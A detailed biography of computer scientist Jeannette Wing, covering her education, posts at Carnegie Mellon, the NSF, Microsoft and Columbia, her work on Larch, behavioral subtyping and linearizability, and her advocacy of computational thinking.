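# Jeannette Wing: a professional biography

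## Who is Jeannette Wing, and how did her career begin?

Jeannette M. Wing is an American computer scientist best known among her colleagues for work in formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify what a computer system should do and prove that it does so. People outside that field mostly know her for "Computational Thinking", a 2006 essay arguing that the concepts of computer science are useful for framing and solving problems in any field. As of December 2026, she is Executive Vice President for Research and Professor of Computer Science at Columbia University in New York. Since November, she has also been interim co-director of the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR), an AI safety center at Binghamton University. Governor Kathy Hochul announced that appointment, according to *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*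 (Keswani, 2026) in Columbia's student newspaper.

She has spent most of her career in universities. The exceptions are three years at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), where she headed the Computer and Information Science and Engineering directorate (CISE), and four and a half years at Microsoft.

| Dates | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| about 1983–1985 | University of Southern California | Assistant professor of computer science |
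| 1985–2012 | Carnegie Mellon University | Faculty member, later President's Professor; head of the Computer Science Department 2004–2007 and 2010–2012 |
| 2007–2010 | National Science Foundation | Assistant Director for CISE |
| 2013–2017 | Microsoft Research | Vice president from January 2013, corporate vice president from July 2013 |
| 2017–2021 | Columbia University | Avanessians Director of the Data Science Institute; Professor of Computer Science |
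| from September 2021 | Columbia University | Executive Vice President for Research |
| from November 2026 | NYCAIRR | Interim co-director |

Carnegie Mellon still counts her as an adjunct professor, according to the official biography on Columbia University's *Jeannette M. Wing* page.

### The MIT years

In the eleventh grade, Wing asked her father, Omar Wing, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia, what engineering was. He told her it was about solving real-world problems using math. Math was her favorite subject, so she chose engineering, as she recalls in the University of York's *Professor Jeannette M Wing*. She went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as an electrical engineering major.

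According to MIT Technology Review, Wing took the major's required programming course, 6.031, Structure and Interpretation of Computer Languages, as a sophomore. There she became interested in the lambda calculus, a notation that the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s. In it, everything is a function, and computing consists only of substituting an argument into the body of a function. With ordinary arithmetic added, λx. x + 1 is the function that adds one, and applying it to 4 means replacing the x in x + 1 with 4.

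Wing says that she even had dreams about the Y operator, a particular expression in this notation. The pure lambda calculus has no way of naming a function, so a function cannot call itself by name, and at first sight it is hard to see how anything in it could repeat. The Y operator gets round the difficulty:

Y = λf. (λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x))

Applying Y to any function F and carrying out the substitutions gives F (Y F), so F receives the function being defined as its argument. If F is the recipe "for 0, return 1; for a larger n, return n times whatever the supplied function gives for n − 1", then Y F is the factorial function, although no part of the definition refers to itself. For 3, it gives 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

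Wing had never seen mathematics of this kind, and she reasoned that if it was part of the foundations of computer science, she wanted to study computer science. But she worried about switching because the field was so new. She later told an MIT audience that she had called her father to ask whether computer science was just a fad, and he assured her that it was here to stay (Stuart, 2019, *Lighting the path*).

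Wing's first two degrees, both from MIT, were in electrical engineering and computer science, which her shorter biographies abbreviate to computer science. Her curriculum vitae, on Columbia University's *Jeannette M. Wing* page, dates both the bachelor's and the master's to June 1979, and a press release from Carnegie Mellon University (2011) gives the same date. Stuart, writing for MIT, uses the alumni notation "'78, SM '79, PhD '83", which seems to put the bachelor's degree in 1978. The two are probably compatible, because the year after an MIT graduate's name generally marks a class and need not match the date on the diploma. Wing was also a student in VI-A, MIT's cooperative program with industry, so it would not be odd for her to have finished both degrees together a year after her class. Without MIT's own degree record, June 1979 is the better-supported date for both.

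Her master's thesis, *Partial-Match Retrieval Using Tries, Hashing, and Superimposed Codes*, dealt with how to find every record in a file that matches a query when the query specifies only some of the fields, such as surname and birth year but not town. The three techniques in the title organize or encode the records so that the computer doesn't have to read all of them. Her advisers were Ronald Rivest at MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, and John Reiser at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm.

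For her doctorate, Wing changed subjects and advisers, working under John Guttag with a minor in logic and number theory. Her thesis, *A Two-tiered Approach to Specifying Programs* (Wing, 1983), is dated May 1983 in MIT's record, and she received the degree in June. The thesis presented a method and a language for specifying programs, and was part of the early work on Larch, the family of specification languages with which she first made her reputation.

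### Bell Laboratories, Xerox PARC and Southern California

Wing worked at Bell Laboratories through the VI-A program, so her time there was before June 1979. She also worked as a student at Xerox PARC, the Palo Alto research center, according to *SoS Paper Competition Review Team*, a page on SoS-VO, an online community for security researchers. A longer biography on another of Columbia University's *Jeannette M. Wing* pages lists the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California (USC) among her early employers. Neither page gives dates for these jobs.

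Her first faculty post was at USC. SoS-VO says it lasted two years, which fits a start after her doctorate in 1983 and a move to Carnegie Mellon in 1985. Some accounts say she started in 1982, before she had finished the degree. That is possible for a new assistant professor, but it fits less well with a two-year post.

She was certainly there in 1984, when she and Daniel Berry of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote *Specifying and Prototyping*, a short paper on how people produce good software. Wing had just written a thesis on specification. The paper considered two methods that had both worked well, in which programmers either write a specification or build a rough prototype before writing the final program. Either way, the final program comes from a second round of careful thinking about the problem. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that this shared feature might matter more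 to success than anything peculiar to either method.

### What a specification is, and what it means to prove a program correct

A specification is a precise statement of what a program or component must do, separate from how it does it. Take a small operation that removes the first item from a list and hands that item back. Its specification has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before anyone calls the operation, and the postcondition is what the operation guarantees when it finishes. Write s for the list beforehand, s′ for the list afterwards and r for the returned item:

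Precondition: s is not empty.

Postcondition: s is r followed by s′.

If the list is 7, 2, 9, then r has to be 7 and the remaining list has to be 2, 9. The caller must make sure the list is not empty, and the implementer may rely on this but must then deliver the postcondition. If someone calls the operation on an empty list, anything may happen, including a crash, and the implementer is not at fault. Neither programmer needs to look at the other's code. The items might be stored side by side in memory or in a chain of linked cells, and switching between the two would not affect the correctness of any program that relies only on the specification.

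Writing a precise postcondition is harder than it looks. "The list becomes one item shorter" is too loose, for example, because an operation that deleted the last item or shuffled the remaining ones would also satisfy it. Soon after she reached Carnegie Mellon, Wing demonstrated the point on a larger scale in *A Larch Specification of the Library Problem* (Wing, 1986), which rewrote informal requirements for a library system in formal notation. Writing the specification, without proving anything about it, exposed mistakes, ambiguities, gaps and premature design decisions in the requirements. The paper is a single worked example, though, and she offered it to support a claim that many in the field were already making.

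Formal verification is the further step of proving that a system satisfies a stated property in every case the specification covers. Suppose the list occupies slots 1 to n in memory. The program copies the item in slot 1 to r. It shifts the others down, copying slot 2 into slot 1, slot 3 into slot 2 and so on up to slot n, then reduces the recorded length by one. To prove this correct, one can use a statement that stays true throughout the shifting, namely that after k shifts, slots 1 to k hold what used to be items 2 to k + 1, and all the slots above k are unchanged.

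Before the first shift, k is 0 and the statement is true because nothing has moved. If it is true after k shifts, the next shift moves the item in slot k + 2, which is still the original one, to slot k + 1, so the statement is also true after k + 1 shifts. Therefore, after n − 1 shifts, slots 1 to n − 1 contain items 2 to n in their old order, and r is the old first item, which is the postcondition. The precondition is needed at the first step because an empty list has no slot 1 to copy.

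This argument doesn't depend on the size of n or on what the items are, so it covers every non-empty list. A test checks the program's answer for only one list. Lists can be any length, so after any number of tests infinitely many lists remain untried, and the program may fail on one of them. For example, it might work for lists of up to 10,000 items but lose the last item of anything longer. Even if we consider only lists of ten 32-bit numbers, there are 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, of them, far too many for any computer to test.

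A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so if the specification omits something the customer wanted, a verified program may lack it too. The proof above also assumes that the compiler and the hardware work. Tests are still useful after verification because they run the real program on a real machine.

### Honors and memberships

Wing's early fellowships were for research. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, made her a fellow in 1998. It cited her research on programming languages, programming methods and formal methods, and her efforts to get software developers to use formal methods. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made her a fellow in 2003 for contributions to methods for software systems. She has also been a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) since at least March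 2011. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2010, in the computer sciences section, according to the Academy's *Jeannette M. Wing*. She has since chaired that section's membership panel and joined the Academy's Council.

Both of Wing's distinguished service awards recognized her advocacy of computational thinking and her performance at the NSF. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic departments and research laboratories, gave her its award in 2011, according to CRA's *Wing and Lickel Recognized for Service* (2011). ACM's award for 2014 also recognized her for "drawing new and diverse audiences" to the field, according to Communications of the ACM's *ACM Announces 2014 Award Recipients*.

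Linköping University in Sweden chose Wing for an honorary doctorate of technology in 2020, for work on computational thinking, formal methods and artificial intelligence. It is her only major honor whose stated grounds include AI. The university postponed the ceremony from May to the fall, according to Columbia Engineering's *Prof. Jeannette M. Wing to Receive Honorary Degree from Linköping University* (2020).

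In February 2024 the National Academy of Engineering elected Wing, according to Columbia Engineering's *Jingguang Chen and Jeannette M. Wing Elected to the National Academy* (2024). The academy cited her formulation and advocacy of computational thinking and her work in formal methods and trustworthy computing. Later that year she received the most technical of her honors when she became the fourth fellow of Formal Methods Europe, which awards the fellowship only once every three years. The reasons given in the association's *FME Fellowship Awarded to Prof. Jeannette Wing* (2024) include Larch, her work on correctness conditions for programs that share data, her rules for when one type of object can stand in for another, and her methods for mapping the routes by which an attacker could break into a system.

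The honors list on Columbia Engineering's *Jeannette Wing* page also includes a 2012 Retrospective Paper Award from SIGSOFT, ACM's software engineering group, and the title "Hero of Computer Science" from the University of York in 2020. Wing belongs to four honor societies (Phi Beta Kappa, Tau Beta Pi, Eta Kappa Nu and Sigma Xi) and to the MIT Corporation, MIT's board of trustees.

The National Academy of Inventors elected Wing a fellow in December 2022, along with two Columbia colleagues, as Evarts (2022) announced in *Shih-Fu Chang, Elizabeth Hillman, and Jeannette Wing Elected to the NAI*. Two versions of her biography on Columbia's websites mistakenly call it the "National Academy of Innovators". The fellowship is for academics who have created or facilitated inventions with a tangible effect on quality of life, economic development and welfare. Evarts lists Wing's fields of research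 but no particular invention.

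## What did her research in formal methods establish?

Wing's best-known technical work is on the Larch specification languages, behavioral subtyping and linearizability. All three concern what a programmer can safely assume about software from its specification alone. Larch is used to write the specification. Behavioral subtyping deals with objects of one type standing in for objects of another, and linearizability deals with several processes using the same object at once. Wing developed all three with other researchers. Two of her collaborators, Barbara Liskov and Maurice Herlihy, had already commented on drafts of her doctoral thesis, according to its acknowledgments.

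### Larch

Wing got the idea of splitting a specification into two levels from John Guttag, her adviser, and Jim Horning, with whom she had exchanged ideas at Xerox PARC. They had hinted at it in a 1980 paper. In her thesis, Wing developed it into a method and a full language. She made explicit which parts of a specification depend on the programming language and how those parts connect to the rest, neither of which Guttag and Horning had done. Her language was for programs written in CLU, which Liskov and her colleagues had designed at MIT.

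One of her examples was a procedure called choose, which takes a set of integers, removes one member and returns it. It is already in the thesis, but the version below comes from Wing's *Writing Larch Interface Language Specifications* (1987). The bottom tier is pure mathematics. Larch's name for a unit of this tier is a trait, and the trait for sets, SetOfE, starts from the empty set and an operator, add, which together can build every finite set. Equations then define the other operators. Here are four of them, in which s is a set and e and e1 are possible members:

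has(empty, e) = false

has(add(s, e), e1) = if e = e1 then true else has(s, e1)

remove(empty, e) = empty

remove(add(s, e), e1) = if e = e1 then remove(s, e1) else add(remove(s, e1), e)

The set containing 7 and 2 is written add(add(empty, 7), 2). Removing 7 starts with the element added last, 2, which stays because it isn't 7. The next element, in add(empty, 7), matches and is removed, leaving add(empty, 2). The last equation continues the removal after a match because the expression may contain 7 twice, and 7 remains a member of the set until both copies are gone.

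Nothing in the trait refers to a computer's memory or to change over time. That is the business of the top tier, the interface specification. Write s for the set before the call, s′ for the set afterwards and i for the returned integer. Then choose has three clauses:

requires: not isEmpty(s)

modifies at most: s

ensures: has(s, i) and s′ = remove(s, i)

The requires and ensures clauses are the precondition and postcondition. The modifies clause allows the procedure to change only s. Without it, a version of choose that also emptied an unrelated set would count as correct. If s contains 7 and 2, the procedure may return either number and leave the other in s, and the implementer can pick whichever is more convenient.

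Wing kept the tiers apart because programming languages differ in how they handle side effects, errors and storage, while the mathematics of sets is the same in all of them. Someone specifying arithmetic, for example, would describe ideal integers in a trait and the machine's word-size limits in an interface specification. The separation also makes traits reusable. Wing specified two set types that both rely on the trait SetOfE, although intersecting two sets with no common elements signals an error in one type and returns an empty set in the other. A project can also have whoever is best at the mathematics write the traits.

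She also proposed checks that a specifier could run before anyone wrote code. One tests whether a procedure's behavior is defined in every state in which someone might call it. Her draft specification of a dictionary failed this check because its procedure for adding a word required that the word not be there already. Wing changed the procedure to signal an error if the word was already there, because she argued that implementers often forget the cases a specification leaves open.

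None of this showed that working programmers would benefit from writing such specifications. Wing's examples were small, and in 1987 she wrote that the approach still needed trials on large, realistic programs. She thought formal specifications would be no more than an academic exercise without software tools to manage them. Larch did prove useful to Wing herself, who used it in both papers discussed next.

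### Behavioral subtyping

In object-oriented programming, an object's type determines which values it can have and which operations, called methods, a program can call on it. A programmer can declare one type to be a subtype of another, its supertype. The language then accepts an object of the subtype wherever the program expects one of the supertype. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), set out when such a declaration is justified. Their Subtype Requirement amounts to this:

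If φ(x) is provable for objects x of type T, then φ(y) must be true for objects y of any subtype S of T.

"Provable" means provable from the specification of T.

Compilers check much less than this. They typically compare signatures, meaning the number and types of a method's arguments and the type of its result. A stack and a queue might both have a method put, which takes an integer, and a method get, which returns one. Their signatures would allow either type to be a subtype of the other. But if a program puts in 1 and then 2, get returns 2 from a stack, which gives back the newest item, and 1 from a queue, which gives back the oldest. A program written for one is therefore unlikely to work with the other.

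A stack can, however, be a subtype of a bag. A bag is a collection that keeps no order and may contain the same number several times. Its get method removes and returns an element, without any promise about which one. Each bag has a fixed bound on its size, and each stack has a similar limit. To compare the two types, Liskov and Wing used an abstraction function, which translates every stack into a bag by forgetting the order:

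A(items, limit) = (the same items without their order, limit)

The stacks [3, 5, 3] and [5, 3, 3], each with limit 10, both become the bag {3, 3, 5} with bound 10, so several stacks can correspond to one bag.

The next step is to match push with put and pop with get. For each pair, the bag method's precondition must imply the stack method's, so that every call that is legal for a bag is legal for a stack. The stack method's postcondition must also imply the bag method's. If the bag isn't empty, for example, the stack isn't either, so a call to pop is legal. On [3, 5, 3], pop returns the last 3 and leaves [3, 5]. In terms of bags, {3, 3, 5} has become {3, 5} and the caller has received a 3, which is one of the results that get allows. The proof works because the specification of get, like that of choose, leaves the choice of element open. A queue can be a subtype of bag for the same reason.

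The stack in this example also has a method that bags lack, swap_top(i), which replaces the top item with i. Most earlier definitions of subtyping ignored extra methods. That is safe if no one else can reach the object, because a program that treats it as a bag will never call swap_top. But Liskov and Wing were interested in Thor, an object-oriented database whose users share objects. If one user sets up a directory of bags and a colleague enters a stack in it, the colleague can call swap_top between two of the owner's calls. The owner then sees different contents in what looks to her like a bag, though she has not changed it. Liskov and Wing thought she should still be able to rely on everything she can prove from the bag's specification.

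Some properties that a programmer can prove about an object concern single states, for instance that a bag never holds more elements than its bound. Others, which Liskov and Wing called history properties, relate an earlier state to a later one, for instance that the bound never changes. They gave two definitions of subtyping, either of which ensures that subtypes preserve history properties.

The constraint definition adds a clause to each specification that states the history properties subtypes must preserve. For bags, the clause requires that the bound never change. For stack to be a subtype of bag, its constraint must imply the bag's. The swap_top method does not change the stack's limit, so it does not violate the constraint.

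The explanation definition does without this clause. Instead, the programmer has to account for each extra method with a short program made up of methods that the supertype already has:

s.swap_top(i) = s.pop(); s.push(i)

This looks like a get followed by a put to someone who knows the object only as a bag. Other users of a bag could have made the same change, so it can't contradict anything provable about bags.

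Both definitions rule out some pairs that look natural. An array isn't a subtype of a sequence, for example, even though it has all of a sequence's methods. A program can read a sequence's elements but can't alter them, while an array also has a store method, which overwrites an element. A user of a sequence can prove that its first element will always be the same, but someone else can change an array's first element by calling store. The array's constraint therefore doesn't imply the sequence's, and no combination of sequence methods can explain store, because none of them changes anything.

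More surprisingly, a 32-bit integer isn't a subtype of a 64-bit one, because some additions that succeed with 64 bits overflow with 32. A 64-bit integer isn't a subtype of a 32-bit one either, since a program may depend on the overflow error. Liskov and Wing instead made both subtypes of a more general integer type, which no one needs to implement.

Liskov and Wing preferred the constraint definition, partly because it makes the specifier's intentions explicit. One of their examples is a window on a screen whose move method accepts only shifts to the northeast. This could be a promise to users that the window never moves any other way, or just a limitation of the method. Under the explanation definition, users can prove that it never does, so a subtype that also moves southwest is illegal. The constraint definition lets the specifier decide whether to make that promise. The drawback is that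 users can rely only on the history properties that the specifier remembered to include. Liskov and Wing put the constraint approach in the title of a later version of the work, *Behavioral Subtyping Using Invariants and Constraints* (1999).

Programmers usually know the underlying idea, which was Liskov's, as the Liskov substitution principle. In her keynote address *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy*, Liskov (1987) proposed that S is a subtype of T if programs written for T behave the same when objects of type S replace objects of type T. She already used stacks and queues as an example of types that fail this test. But she offered the rule as an intuition, and nobody can test it directly on all possible programs. The 1994 definitions replace it with a small number of proofs about two specifications.

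Liskov (2013) cited the keynote for the principle in her lecture slides. In a 2016 interview, she recalled that Wing had suggested they work out precisely what the informal rule meant. Liskov and Wing did not divide the credit in their joint paper, though its specifications are in Larch and its argument that subtypes keep the provable properties of their supertypes follows the approach of Wing's thesis. They also acknowledged Pierre America's earlier work, which had similar rules for preconditions and postconditions but did not deal with history properties.

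Liskov and Wing justified their definitions only informally. The main formal result came from Leavens and Naumann (2015), in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning*. The usual shortcut for verifying a method call is to use the specification of the type declared in the program, even though the object may belong to a subtype. Leavens and Naumann proved, for a language similar to Java, that behavioral subtyping is both necessary and sufficient for this shortcut to be valid. The shortcut lets programmers add new subtypes without verifying the old code again.

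Their condition is also slightly more permissive than the 1994 rule for postconditions. Suppose that pop accepts an empty stack, returns 0 and changes nothing. The 1994 rule, read literally, rejects this because 0 is not an element of the empty bag. Leavens and Naumann explain in *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction* that the supertype's postcondition need only hold for calls that meet its precondition, and get's precondition rules out an empty bag. Their proof covers only sequential programs, so it doesn't settle the case of simultaneous users that Liskov and Wing had in mind.

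The guide also illustrates how little a weak specification guarantees. It specifies a set of integers whose add method must leave the new number in the set and not make the set smaller. One subtype can represent only unbroken ranges, so adding 10 to the range from 1 to 3 produces the range from 1 to 10. That subtype is a legitimate behavioral subtype, although hardly anyone would expect a set to behave that way.

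In the Java Modeling Language, a notation for specifying Java programs, every subtype inherits the method specifications, invariants and history constraints of its supertypes. According to the language manual's chapter *Specification Inheritance*, which cites Liskov and Wing, this forces subtypes to be behavioral subtypes.

### Linearizability

Preconditions and postconditions describe one operation at a time. If two processes use a queue at once, one operation may begin before another has finished, and it's no longer obvious what "before" and "after" refer to. Wing and Herlihy, by then her colleague at Carnegie Mellon, addressed this problem in *Linearizability* (1990), which proposed that each operation should appear to take effect at a single instant between its call and its return.

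Their formal definition is about histories, which are lists of calls and returns in the order in which they happen. Some calls may still be waiting to return at the end. A history is linearizable if one can add returns for some of these, drop the rest, and then find a sequential order of the operations, one after another, such that:

1. every process gets the same results as in the original history, and the results obey the object's ordinary specification;

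2. if one operation returned before another was called, it also comes first in the sequential order.

Operations that overlap in time may go in either order. Here are two of the paper's histories for a queue that starts out empty, with processes A and B:

| Step | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A calls enqueue x | A calls enqueue x |
| 2 | B calls enqueue y | A's enqueue returns |
| 3 | B's enqueue returns | B calls enqueue y |
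| 4 | A's enqueue returns | A calls dequeue |
| 5 | B calls dequeue | B's enqueue returns |
| 6 | B's dequeue returns x | A's dequeue returns y |
| 7 | A calls dequeue | |
| 8 | A's dequeue returns y | |
| 9 | A calls enqueue z | |

History 1 is linearizable. The enqueues of x and y overlap, so we may put x first even though B's call returned sooner. The sequential order is then enqueue x, enqueue y, dequeue x, dequeue y. The enqueue of z is still in progress and can go at the end or be left out.

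History 2 isn't linearizable. A finished adding x before B began adding y, so x must be ahead of y in the queue. The dequeue overlaps with B's enqueue and may come before or after it, but should return x either way.

Herlihy and Wing proved that linearizability is what they called a local property, meaning that a whole system is linearizable if and only if each object in it is. They did this by showing that the sequential orders of the separate objects can't conflict. Informally, every operation on every object appears to take effect at some instant, and the order of these instants in time gives a single order for the entire system that agrees with the one chosen for each object. Different programmers can thus build and verify a queue and a counter separately, and the combination will still be linearizable.

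Sequential consistency, an older condition introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, lacks this property. It also requires a legal sequential order, but that order has to preserve only the sequence of operations within each process, not the timing between processes. Suppose A finishes adding x to a queue, B then adds y, and B's next dequeue returns y. This is sequentially consistent, because the order can place both of B's operations before A's, but it isn't linearizable, because x was in the queue first.

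To show that sequential consistency isn't local, Herlihy and Wing used two queues, p and q. Process A adds x to p and later to q, while process B adds y to q and later to p. Then A removes y from p, and B removes x from q. Each queue is sequentially consistent by itself, but only if y was added to p before x, and x was added to q before y. Since each process's own operations must also stay in order, B's addition to p must come before A's addition to p, which comes before A's addition to q, which comes before B's addition to q, which comes before B's addition to p. This is circular, so no single order works for both queues.

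Herlihy and Wing also adapted the abstraction function to simultaneous use. For example, a queue may be stored in an array, where a process adds an item by reserving the next free slot and then writing to it. Process A reserves slot 1 but pauses before writing x. Process B then reserves slot 2, writes y and returns. If a third process dequeues immediately, it finds slot 1 empty and gets y, but if A writes x first, the third process gets x. Both outcomes are linearizable, but no single value for the queue after B returns is compatible with both. They therefore made the abstraction function return a set of possible values, and used this to prove the array queue correct.

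Linearizability covers single operations on single objects. If a program moves money by withdrawing from one account and then depositing in another, another process may read the balances between the two steps and find the money in neither account, even if both accounts are linearizable. Databases often need serializability, under which whole groups of operations, called transactions, appear to run one after another. Herlihy and Wing considered it the better choice for programs that must maintain relationships between several objects. However, a transaction may have to wait or start again, whereas linearizability by itself never forces an operation to wait if it is defined in every state.

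Linearizability has recently been used to test etcd, the database in which Kubernetes keeps its record of a computing cluster. Etcd's developers deliberately induce failures while it runs and check whether the resulting histories are linearizable.

### Security and privacy

Wing later applied formal methods to security. She and her colleagues used a model of a network to automatically generate attack graphs, which show the sequences of steps an intruder could take to reach a goal such as control of a server. During a sabbatical at Microsoft in 2002–2003, she began working on how to measure a system's attack surface, roughly the ways an attacker can get into it. The measure is useful for comparing two versions of a program, although a smaller surface doesn't mean the code behind it is free of bugs. She also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft on privacy compliance, where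 the specification is a privacy policy and an automated checker looks for programs that use personal data in ways the policy forbids.

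## What did she do at Carnegie Mellon, the National Science Foundation and Microsoft?

### Carnegie Mellon

Wing did most of the research described above as a faculty member at Carnegie Mellon, where she also ran degree programs for many years. She was the associate department head in charge of the doctoral program in computer science for nine years. From about 1999 to 2004 she was associate dean for academic affairs in the School of Computer Science, which includes the Computer Science Department. In that role she oversaw and standardized nine doctoral and twelve master's programs, according to Schaffhauser (2010), in *Carnegie Mellon Appoints Head of Computer Science Department*.

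In 1993 Wing and her colleagues redesigned the master's program in software engineering around five new core courses, and she taught three of them. By 2004 students in India, South Korea and South Africa were taking these courses by distance learning, according to Carnegie Mellon Today's *Laura Lee and Jeannette Wing Named to Top Administrative Positions*.

Wing became head of the department in 2004, when her predecessor, Randal Bryant, became dean of the school. MIT Technology Review describes her as the first woman to head a top computer science school's department. She left for the NSF in 2007. McCloskey (2007) reported in *CMU Goes Inside for New Computer Science Leader* that Peter Lee, a colleague who worked on programming languages, succeeded her on July 1. Three years later Lee left for DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and Wing took the job back on July 1, 2010. Her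 second term ended when she joined Microsoft in January 2013. She has put her total time as head at five and a half years, which matches these dates.

The best-documented initiative of her time as head is the Center for Computational Thinking, which opened in 2007 with support from Microsoft. In an interview with Knies (2013), *Wing Surveys Her New Opportunity*, she recalled that she had begun discussing a joint center with Rick Rashid, the founder of Microsoft Research, soon after becoming head. The center paid for basic research and brought Microsoft's researchers together with Carnegie Mellon's faculty and students.

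### Computational thinking

The center took its name from "Computational Thinking," a three-page essay that Wing had published in Communications of the ACM in March 2006. She argued that computer scientists have ways of thinking that would help everyone, and that children should learn them alongside reading, writing and arithmetic. These include breaking a large problem into parts, choosing a good way to represent it, and ignoring details that don't matter at the moment. She did not mean that everyone should learn to program. Seymour Papert, one of the creators of the children's programming language Logo, had already used the phrase "computational thinking" in a 1980 book.

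One of the essay's everyday examples is deciding when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. Wing connected this with online algorithms, which make each decision without knowing what will come next. She didn't work the example out, but the standard solution is to rent until the total spent on renting equals the price of the skis, then buy. If renting costs $50 a day and a pair of skis costs $500, a beginner should rent for ten days and buy on the eleventh. If she gives up within ten days, she has spent as little as possible. If she continues, she spends $1,000 in total, when buying at the start would have cost $500. The rule therefore guarantees that she spends at most twice what she would have spent with perfect foresight. A computer can use the same rule to decide how long to leave an idle disk spinning before switching it off.

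The clearest effect on schools came through the Advanced Placement (AP) program, in which American high school students take college-level courses and a national exam. In 2008 students took 15,999 AP tests in computer science, against 222,835 in the more popular of the two calculus courses. Wing, by then at the NSF, thought AP offered the best hope of nationwide change because thousands of separate authorities run American schools. In Wing (2009), *Educating Future Generations in Computing*, she announced that CISE was working with the College Board, which runs AP, on a new course on concepts such as abstraction, algorithms and the limits of what computers can do. There was also a plan to find 10,000 teachers in 10,000 schools to teach it. The course, AP Computer Science Principles, opened nationally in 2016. Wing promoted the project, but others, including Owen Astrachan of Duke University,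 did much of the design.

England's national curriculum, which has included computing since 2014, also lists computational thinking among the subject's aims. Her influence on universities is harder to trace. Columbia University's *President Bollinger Names Microsoft Research Head Jeannette Wing to Lead Columbia's Data* (2017) credits the essay with helping to revive computer science teaching after the dot-com bust. But in fall 2008, more than two years after the essay appeared, only 1.0 percent of American college freshmen planned to major in computer science, 70 percent fewer than in 2000. Enrollments later recovered, but during a technology boom that would probably have attracted students anyway.

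Critics have complained that the term "computational thinking" is vague. Wing partly agreed in her interview with Knies. She thought "using concepts in computer science" was a fair summary but not a helpful one, because it leaves open what those concepts are. She defined the term more fully as the thought processes involved in formulating a problem and expressing its solution so that a computer, "human or machine", can effectively carry it out. She emphasized formulating the problem. People can struggle for years with a problem that has an efficient solution once someone phrases it differently.

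In *Remaining Trouble Spots with Computational Thinking* (2017), Peter Denning, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, objected that definitions of this kind say too little about the machine. For Denning, the steps of an algorithm have to control some model of a computer without any need for human judgment, so a recipe that calls for salt to taste would not qualify. He also questioned whether computational thinking benefits everyone and whether teachers can measure it. Denning had a connection to Wing's efforts, as he and Astrachan had received the first two Distinguished Education Fellow grants from CISE in July 2007, according to CRA's *CISE Awards Distinguished Education Fellow Grants* (2007).

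Wing's definition answers some of this. To a computer scientist, an "effective" procedure is one that can be followed mechanically, and she told Knies that she meant such words technically. But a teacher can't work out from the definition what a ten-year-old should be able to do. Wing knew this was a gap. Mathematics has a familiar progression from numbers in kindergarten to calculus in twelfth grade, and while at the NSF she had CISE fund National Academies workshops to help find an equivalent for computing.

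Evidence that the skills carry over to other subjects is mixed. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 105 studies and found that learning to program improved performance on tests of other skills by about half a standard deviation on average. The gains were largest for creative thinking, mathematical skills and reflecting on one's own thinking, and smallest for literacy and school achievement. Gains were also smaller in studies that gave the comparison group other instruction, so extra teaching of any kind may explain part of the average gain.

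A French experiment had less encouraging results. In *Impact of Programming on Primary Mathematics Learning*, Laurent and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned fourth- and fifth-grade classes to learn three mathematical topics with or without the programming language Scratch. The Scratch classes did slightly worse on all three, by 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations. Both papers tested programming lessons, and Wing had said that computational thinking was more than programming. Even so, her claim that it would help people in every field needs evidence that the skills transfer to other subjects, and the better-controlled studies provide less of it.

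### The National Science Foundation

Wing became head of CISE on July 1, 2007, succeeding Peter Freeman. The directorate pays for computing research, mostly at universities. Researchers submit proposals, outside experts review them, and CISE's program directors choose which to support. Its three divisions covered theory and the foundations of software and hardware; computer systems and networks; and artificial intelligence, robotics, databases and the ways people use computers. CISE received far more good proposals than it could fund. It had funded 32 percent of proposals in 2000 but expected to fund no more than 21 percent in 2007.

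CISE's budget for fiscal 2007 was $526.68 million, according to the 2009 edition of NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, part of the agency's annual budget request. NSF as a whole provided 86 percent of federal support for basic computer science research at universities, a category that excludes applied research and work in companies and government laboratories. Accounts of Wing's appointment often include versions of these two figures that need correcting. Nextgov's *NSF names new CISE assistant director* (2007), for example, gives CISE a budget of $527 million and credits it with providing 86 percent of all federally funded research in computer science. Other accounts put the budget at "more than" $527 million.

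By fiscal 2010, CISE's budget had reached $619 million, 17 percent more than in 2007. It had also received $235 million from the 2009 economic stimulus, according to Schaffhauser. Wing argued for the money, but presidents propose such budgets and Congress decides on them. For 2008, her first year, the NSF had requested a 9 percent increase for CISE, and Congress provided 1.5 percent. CRA's *FY 09 Budget Close-Up* (2008) reported that the missing $39 million would have funded about 325 grants and supported more than 400 graduate students. Even the 2010 budget was below the $639 million that the NSF had requested for 2009.

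Wing inherited the NSF program closest to her essay, Cyber-enabled Discovery and Innovation (CDI), which supported research that used ideas from computing to advance other sciences. One suggested project was to predict tornadoes and flash floods with networks of instruments that adjust themselves as the weather changes. The NSF had proposed CDI in February 2007, five months before Wing arrived, with a budget of $52 million across the whole agency. The 2008 edition of NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* already listed deeper "computational thinking" in all the NSF's fields among the expected results. The agency later put her essay first on the program's list of references, so people at the NSF probably knew of her idea before she arrived.

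At the National Science Foundation, Wing energetically promoted the Cyber-Enabled Discovery and Innovation (CDI) program. Tekinay and Wing summed it up as computational thinking for science and engineering (2007, *Cyber-Enabled Discovery and Innovation*). CDI received $48 million in 2008, including $20 million from CISE, which led the program. Researchers submitted about 1,300 preliminary proposals for roughly 30 awards, according to Wing's slides for CISE's advisory committee (2008, *State of NSF and CISE*).

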